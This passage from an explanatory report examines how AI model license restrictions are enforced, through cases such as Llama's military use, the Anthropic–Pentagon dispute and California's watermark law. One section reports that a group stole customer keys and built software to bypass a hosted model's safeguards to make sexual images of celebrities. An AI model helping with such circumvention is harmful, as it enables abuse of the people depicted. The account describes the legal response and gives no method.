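In a takedown notice under American law, the sender claims to own a copyright. A website that removes the material promptly is protected from liability, so it has good reason to comply without checking whether weights can be copyrighted. Takedowns are therefore cheap and quick for a developer, and they work even if the copyright claim would fail in court. But they affect only the sites that receive them. The LLaMA weights kept circulating between private computers, and Meta released Llama 2 to the public in July 2023.

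#### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from a leading research institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. Their paper described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had fine-tuned to gather and process intelligence. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and broke its acceptable use policy.

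The evidence was unusually good because the researchers themselves had named the base model and described the military purpose. The violation was also clear, since Meta's policy forbids military use. But Meta could do very little, because the model was already on the researchers' computers, a Chinese court would be unlikely to order a military institute to delete it, and an American judgment would have no effect in China.

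Within days, Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama, an exception it could make because it owned the model. The ban therefore let Meta decide which armies had permission to use Llama, but it could not stop an army from using the model without permission.

#### Stolen access to a hosted service

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group over misuse of a service that Microsoft runs itself. The group had stolen customers' access keys to the hosted OpenAI models and built software to get around the safeguards. It sold access to others, who used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and Microsoft later named several of the people it held responsible.

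This is consistent with Henderson and Lemley's finding, because Microsoft relied mainly on laws against computer intrusion and related wrongs, and did not need to prove a breach of its use policy. Microsoft could also cut off the stolen keys and trace the group through its own records, neither of which it could have done if the group had downloaded an open-weight image generator.

#### Cursor and Kimi

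A dispute over attribution ended much faster. Moonshot AI releases its Kimi K2.5 model under the MIT license with one added condition, that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it had started from Kimi. A user noticed "kimi" in the model's technical name and posted about it.

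Cursor soon confirmed where the model came from and admitted it should have said so at launch. Moonshot then publicly welcomed Cursor's use of its model and described it as part of an authorized commercial arrangement through a hosting company. Nobody had to decide whether the display condition applied to Cursor or whether the arrangement replaced that condition.

Public embarrassment worked here because the omission was easy to understand, a single piece of text revealed it, and Cursor cared what programmers thought of the company. A person who uses a model to send threats leaves no such clue in a product and has no reputation with developers to protect.

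### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most serious conflict over use restrictions so far was between Anthropic and a far more powerful customer, the US Department of Defense. The two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports from a later court opinion.

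In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such language, and the company refused.

The government did more than end a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. On March 6, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

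Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had used two different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Declined to pause the designation on April 8 |
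| Main ruling | Found it unlawful in August | Upheld it by two votes to one on September 25 |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, called the government's record "slim". She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage (quoted in Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The majority in Washington found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk covered by the other statute.

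Both decisions can stand because they concern different legal powers. The September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. Press Rundown reports that the court delayed the ruling's effect and that Anthropic was considering further review. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, criticizes the decision for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

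Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's restrictions bound the Pentagon, so the case is poor evidence about whether such terms are enforceable, but it does show how they work in a negotiation. Anthropic could refuse to drop its two bans, and a company that hosts its own model can usually back up such a refusal by withholding access. Anthropic lost a major customer as a result, and everyone who sold to that customer came under pressure, so a smaller company might well have given in.

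An open-weight developer could not withhold a model that had already been downloaded. If the Pentagon used Llama in a way Meta had not authorized, Meta also could not get a court order to stop any copyright infringement, because 28 U.S.C. § 1498 only lets copyright owners claim money from the US government. A contract claim against the government would normally lead to money too.

An "any lawful use" term conflicts only with restrictions that go further than the law. It conflicts with OpenRAIL-M's bans on medical advice and on generating information for law enforcement, and with Meta's ban on military use, but not with a ban on fraud, which is already illegal. A department that insists on the term would need a waiver from the developer of nearly any model with a behavioral use clause, but could use a model under Apache 2.0 or MIT without one. In March 2026, the General Services Administration,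 which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a similar term for its own AI contracts. If such terms become common, they will give developers who want government customers another reason to choose a permissive license.

### Websites and public authorities

Hugging Face can remove a model without proving that anyone broke a license. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on posts from an abusive message board and used it to run bots that posted there. Hugging Face first limited access to the model and then disabled downloads. The base model's license, Apache 2.0, doesn't restrict use, so the platform acted on its own judgment about harm.

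Websites also respond to outside owners whose rights are clear. Jewitt and colleagues describe Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books that circulated labeled as MIT-licensed. In 2023, a Danish organization that represents rights holders forced its withdrawal. The books were clearly under copyright, so the organization had a far stronger claim than Meta had over LLaMA. The removal did not affect models that companies had already trained on the collection.

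Developers can also try to prevent violations by gating a model on Hugging Face, so that people must accept the license before they get access, as Meta does for Llama 2. They can reject individual requests too. Gating creates a record of who agreed to the terms, which is valuable evidence in a contract dispute, but gating no longer controls access once an approved user uploads a copy elsewhere.

Public authorities can sue over the misuse of a model without relying on its license. In August 2024, the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of websites that turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nude images. The city asked for injunctions and civil penalties under California's law against unfair business practices. Henderson and Lemley cite the complaint, *People v. Sol Ecom*, for its account of how people had modified open models to make such images. By mid-2025, one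 operator had settled and several of the sites had gone offline.

The developer of an image generator would have had a much harder case. It would have had to show that a particular website ran its model, that the operator had accepted its license or infringed a copyright, and that the law allowed a remedy. San Francisco only had to show what the websites sold, which they advertised openly. The lawsuit also protected people depicted in images from models with permissive licenses or no license.

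Public enforcement reaches only illegal conduct, so it would not stop a lawful use that a developer dislikes, such as planning a military exercise. Operators abroad may ignore an American court. A government may also want a use that the license forbids, as in Anthropic's case, and the private license is then one of the few restraints left.

### Who has reason and means to act

| Party | Motive | Money | Evidence |
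|---|---|---|---|
| Large open-weight developer | Strong for its brand and revenue, weaker for misuse by strangers | Yes | Public copies of the model, but rarely how people use it |
| University or volunteer project | Often strong | Rarely | The same |
| Company that passes the model on | Weak, because the offenders are its customers | Varies | Good if it runs the model for them |
| Operator of a hosted service | Strong | Usually | Account records, prompts and outputs |
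| Website that shares models | Its reputation and legal risk | Usually | Public files and complaints |
| Victim | Strong | Rarely | The harm, but seldom which model caused it |
| Public authority | Depends on its priorities | Yes | Can demand records from companies |

An operator of a hosted service is the only private party in the table that usually has all three, and it can often act without going to court. OpenAI has repeatedly identified covert influence campaigns on its service and closed the accounts behind them. When people run models themselves, different parties usually have the evidence and the motive. A victim has the threatening message, but the model is on the sender's computer and the developer has the license.

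A developer might combine these by working with a victim. But as with the bans on distillation, losing in court would help everyone else the developer might want to sue, and a ruling that nobody owns model weights would also undermine takedown notices like Meta's. The best test case would therefore involve strong proof of a use that few judges would want to defend, and a defendant who clicked to accept the license, lives in a country that would enforce the judgment, and can pay. Such a defendant has probably also broken criminal law, which gives the developer a reason to leave the case to a prosecutor.

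## Proposals to make restrictions combine and hold

Few developers can bring a test case, so most proposals for making use restrictions work don't depend on one. The proposals are to standardize the clauses, write licenses that fit models better, have websites display and check the terms, or leave harmful uses to legislation.

### Standard clauses

Anyone who merges two models under different RAILs has to compare two lists of forbidden uses that often differ only slightly. In 2024, McDuff and colleagues argued for "standardized customization", which would remove accidental differences between licenses while keeping deliberate ones. Developers would choose clauses from a shared library with fixed wording. The license for a medical model could include clauses that are not in the license for a video game model, but any two licenses that banned harassment would use the same wording. One developer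 they interviewed had decided against modifying an existing license because people would find it hard "to know the difference between license A and B". Interviewees also suggested a questionnaire with boxes to tick.

RAIL's license generator is much like that questionnaire. The developer picks a type of license (open, proprietary or research-only) and what it covers (a model, source code, an application or some combination). Each license contains ten mandatory clauses, plus any of fifteen optional ones the developer chooses. It also gets a unique identifier and a record of the template version used. In the 308 licenses that McDuff and colleagues analyzed in 2025, developers chose clauses against deception, lawbreaking and malware most often and those about risks of death or injury least often. On average, they put more restrictions on models than on source code.

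The generator makes the wording of clauses more uniform, but its optional clauses allow thousands of different licenses. McDuff and colleagues report that people are converging on common configurations, but also describe the choices of optional clauses as varied.

For merging, fixed wording matters more than the number of licenses. If one model's license adds optional clauses A and B, and another's adds B and C, a merge of the two has to carry the mandatory clauses plus A, B and C. The generator could have produced a license with exactly those clauses, and a program could work out the combination from the identifiers. With BigScience's and BigCode's lists, somebody has to judge which version of each clause is broader. The advantage disappears if people edit the generated text or if RAIL rewords a clause in a later template.

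The generator is less helpful to readers, because two licenses can both be called OpenRAIL-M and forbid different things, and a short name could not list fifteen options. It has also had little influence so far. Even if each of the 308 licenses covered a different model, together they would cover less than 1% of the roughly 79,000 restricted models in the same paper.

The engineering association IEEE (2025) now also sells a formal standard, the 19-page IEEE 2840, on how to write a responsible AI license. Work on it began in 2019, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing* (2024). The standard defines the kinds of clauses that a compliant license must include and lets licensors add others. McDuff and colleagues hope it will make licenses more consistent and easier to track.

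Licenses that comply with the standard can still be incompatible, because each licensor defines what counts as a derivative, and one might include distilled models while another does not. A standard list of restrictions would help most if licenses accepted it as a substitute for their own lists, much as version 2.0 of the Mozilla license accepts the GPL. But a developer who had added a clause because of a model's medical risks would not want a general list to replace it.

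### Licenses written for models

Duan and colleagues, who built the ModelGo license checker, have also drafted a family of ModelGo licenses. A developer chooses among a few sets of conditions, as with Creative Commons, and the checker can process the licenses as rules. Two of them, ModelGo-Zero and ModelGo-Attribution, have been submitted to the OSI, according to the *For Approval* discussion on its license review list. The family keeps the number of licenses small, but it would make merging easier only if many developers adopted it, and until then it gives people more licenses to read. Any of the licenses that restricted uses would also fail the OSI's definition.

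Chae and colleagues start from Apache 2.0 because developers of open-weight models already use it more than any other license. Their draft replaces software terms such as "Work" with "Model" and puts the notices in the model card. A new section 10 requires every use of the model, its derivatives and its outputs to follow an attached policy, and lets the licensor end the license after a serious breach. The attached policy is Meta's list of prohibited uses for Llama 4. Putting the permission and the restrictions in one document fixes the main weakness of publishing a separate policy beside Apache 2.0.

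However, the draft still defines "License" as sections 1 through 9, as the original does, so the new section 10 falls outside the "License" that redistributors must pass on. A court might treat this as a drafting mistake, but a defendant could use it to argue that the policy does not limit the copyright permission. Copying Meta's policy in full would also bring in Meta's exclusion of Europeans from multimodal models.

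The draft's terms on distillation cause a bigger problem. The draft allows people to train other models on a model's outputs, but it borrows Meta's rule that the new model's name must begin with the original's. Conflicts are rare when only Meta has such a rule. In a standard license, the rule would make the license incompatible with itself, as TeX's is, because a model trained on outputs from two models under that license would need a name that begins with both of theirs. Listing the source models in the model card would give readers the same information without the conflict.

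The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open source projects, instead built a license with no use restrictions, OpenMDW, which covers a model together with its data, code and documentation. The foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) criticizes software licenses because they weren't designed for models, and community licenses because they exclude some users and uses.

| | Revised Apache 2.0 (Chae and colleagues) | OpenMDW 1.1 (Linux Foundation) |
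|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Meta's list for Llama 4 | None |
| Models trained on outputs | Allowed, but the name must begin with the original model's name | Allowed, with no duties |
| What must go with a copy | The license, the notices and a record of changes | The license and the notices |
| What can end the whole license | A serious breach of the use policy | A patent or copyright suit over the model |

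OpenMDW grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law at once. Doubts about whether copyright covers weights therefore matter little, because recipients may use the model either way. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted version 1.1 to the OSI in August and reported that Nvidia had already used it for 19 models. Linux Foundation (2026) had announced in May that Nvidia would adopt it for future releases in four model families.

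Models under OpenMDW are easy to combine because the license has no use restrictions. For anyone who thinks such restrictions prevent harm, their absence is a reason to reject OpenMDW. OpenMDW also cannot remove terms that a model has inherited. *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*, also from the Linux Foundation, explains that OpenMDW does not cover anything in a package that is under another license, and the license text makes recipients responsible for clearing other people's rights. Labeling a fine-tune of Llama as OpenMDW would therefore be as misleading as labeling it MIT.

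The clause on lawsuits is more controversial. A novelist who used an OpenMDW model to write letters, and then sued its developer for infringing the copyright in her books, would lose permission to use the model. In the *For Approval* discussion, a critic pointed out that a license cited as a precedent for this clause ends only if the user files a patent suit. A defender replied that such objections belonged in a debate about changing the OSI's criteria. Richard Fontana warned the OSI against applying a looser standard to "AI licenses", since people could use OpenMDW for ordinary software too.

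### Checks when people upload and download

Better licenses only help if users see them, so model hosting sites could do more to display inherited terms. Hugging Face already has an optional field for naming a model's parent and lets developers require users to accept a license before downloading. A hosting site could make the field compulsory, look up the parent's license, and reject an MIT label on a fine-tune of an older Gemma model. The download page could show all the inherited terms and ask the user to accept them.

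Chae and colleagues propose several parts of such a system. Users would acknowledge safety information when they download a model and could report misuse through a structured form. Websites would give well-documented models more prominence and could remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Software would automatically pass information about a model's origin on to its fine-tunes, and developers would sign model cards cryptographically so that others could detect changes.

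They also offer a template for a "safety card" that lists a model's base model, any merging, and any other model whose outputs or feedback shaped its training. Unlike a comparison of weights, the card would show distillation if the developer filled it in honestly.

Requiring users to accept license terms at download would also solve part of the contract problem. In the earlier example, C downloaded B's mislabeled fine-tune without seeing A's terms. If the website had traced the model to A and made C accept A's terms, A would have a contract claim against C even if nobody owned the weights. The website's own user agreement could have a similar effect if it required users to follow the license of every model they download and named the developers as beneficiaries. Either way, A could still lose to a preemption defense.

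These measures work best against honest mistakes, because someone who wants to hide a parent model can enter a false one. Much of the burden would fall on honest users. They could be shown several licenses and use policies for the merge with 19 known ancestors, though few people read even one. Programs that now download models automatically would need someone to accept the terms first. A website with strict rules might lose uploads to one without them.

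### Laws that require or reward certain terms

California has written a license term into law. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the state's Business and Professions Code, applies to anyone who produces a publicly accessible generative AI system with more than a million monthly visitors or users. These providers must put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio their systems create. The marker, which is not required for text, must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation.

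A provider that licenses its system must contractually require the licensee to keep the system's ability to add the marker. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The law was due to take effect in January 2026, but an amendment delayed it. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that the first requirements began to apply on August 2.

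Part of the mandate does not depend on the license. A provider that breaks the law faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The state attorney general, or a city or county lawyer, can also ask a court to stop a licensee who keeps using the system after revocation, without having to prove that anyone owns the weights. Henderson and Lemley underrate this part of the mandate. They doubt that courts would enforce the license term, so they call the mandate a best-effort approach with very little incentive to comply.

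The greater weakness is that violations are hard to detect, as with other terms for open-weight models. The provider doesn't have to revoke a license unless it knows about the change. Users of a downloadable model are also hard to count, so a developer may not know whether the law applies.

The law is also hard to reconcile with common open licenses. Apache 2.0 grants an irrevocable copyright license and does not require anyone to preserve a marker. A developer whose image generator had enough users to be covered could hardly comply if it released the model under Apache 2.0 alone. OpenMDW also lacks a term requiring the marker to be kept, and OpenRAIL-M has the same problem with revocation. A separate agreement at download could add the duty to keep the marker, but it would also have to override the irrevocable grant.

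From January 1, 2027, the amendment also prohibits websites that offer weights for download from knowingly offering systems that do not add the markers. This rule could have more effect than the license term because a few websites distribute most open-weight models. Its scope is unclear because the duty to add markers applies only to providers with more than a million users, but the rule for websites does not repeat that threshold. Read strictly, it could cover a hobbyist's image generator with forty users.

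The EU's AI Act instead rewards developers for choosing an open license. It requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. Chae and colleagues explain that a model under a "free and open-source license" is exempt if its weights and information about its architecture and use are public. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

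The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude from the exemption licenses limited to research or noncommercial use, and licenses whose terms depend on the number of users. But they allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. Meta's threshold of 700 million monthly users should therefore disqualify the Llama 4 license, whatever its use policy contains. OpenRAIL-M is more likely to qualify, though its ban on disparaging people hardly seems a proportionate response to a serious danger. A developer who wants to be sure of the exemption has a reason to choose Apache 2.0, even though the Commission is more tolerant of use restrictions than the OSI.

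Other public bodies also disagree about these clauses. McDuff and colleagues note that PEReN, a French government center for digital regulation, prefers highly open models whose license "does not allow unethical usage". The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open technology for international development, requires an OSI-approved license for software. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that RAILs do not meet this standard, and that experts working with the alliance moved harm prevention to other parts of the certification. They also interviewed a software developer who objected even to a term against breaking the law, because users would have to ask the owner which law it meant.

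### Public law or private terms

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures and courts decide which uses of AI to forbid. Many uses that companies prohibit are already illegal in many places, including defamation and child sexual abuse material. They think lawmakers should also prohibit others, such as making sexual images of people without their consent. Such a law would apply to C, who never saw A's license, and to someone using a model under the MIT license.

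They also argue that legislation goes through a political process, while a company writes its terms alone and has more reason to enforce a ban on competitors than a ban on harassment. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though the companies' terms prohibited such uses. The terms can also obstruct useful research. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids circumventing safety measures and has no exception for researchers who test them in good faith. Some AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of distillation.

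McDuff and colleagues accept that governments are better placed to deal with new technology in the long term, but argue that licenses can fill the gap until governments legislate. A license can be tailored to a particular model's weaknesses. A translation model that often gets words wrong may be good enough for a restaurant menu but dangerous for a medical record, and a general law can hardly set a separate rule for every model. A license can also accompany a model into countries that have no AI law.

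The argument about particular models is the strongest of these, because it would still apply after legislatures had caught up. The argument about borders is much weaker in practice. Meta's ban on military use still covered Llama in China, but it gave Meta no way to stop the researchers there. How well licenses work as a stopgap depends on whether people follow them voluntarily, and some probably do. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts even when the law would not enforce them. A company may also comply to avoid the cost of a lawsuit it would probably win.

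Private terms can also cover conduct that American legislatures may not be able to ban. The First Amendment limits laws against some hate speech and disinformation, but a developer can refuse to license a model for such speech. Henderson and Lemley see losing this option as a real drawback of weak enforcement, and they would welcome enforcement of some narrow, specific terms on responsible use. They worry more about broad terms, which could let a few companies decide what information people can get from AI, and they consider a blanket ban on using models for medical diagnosis arguably harmful to society.
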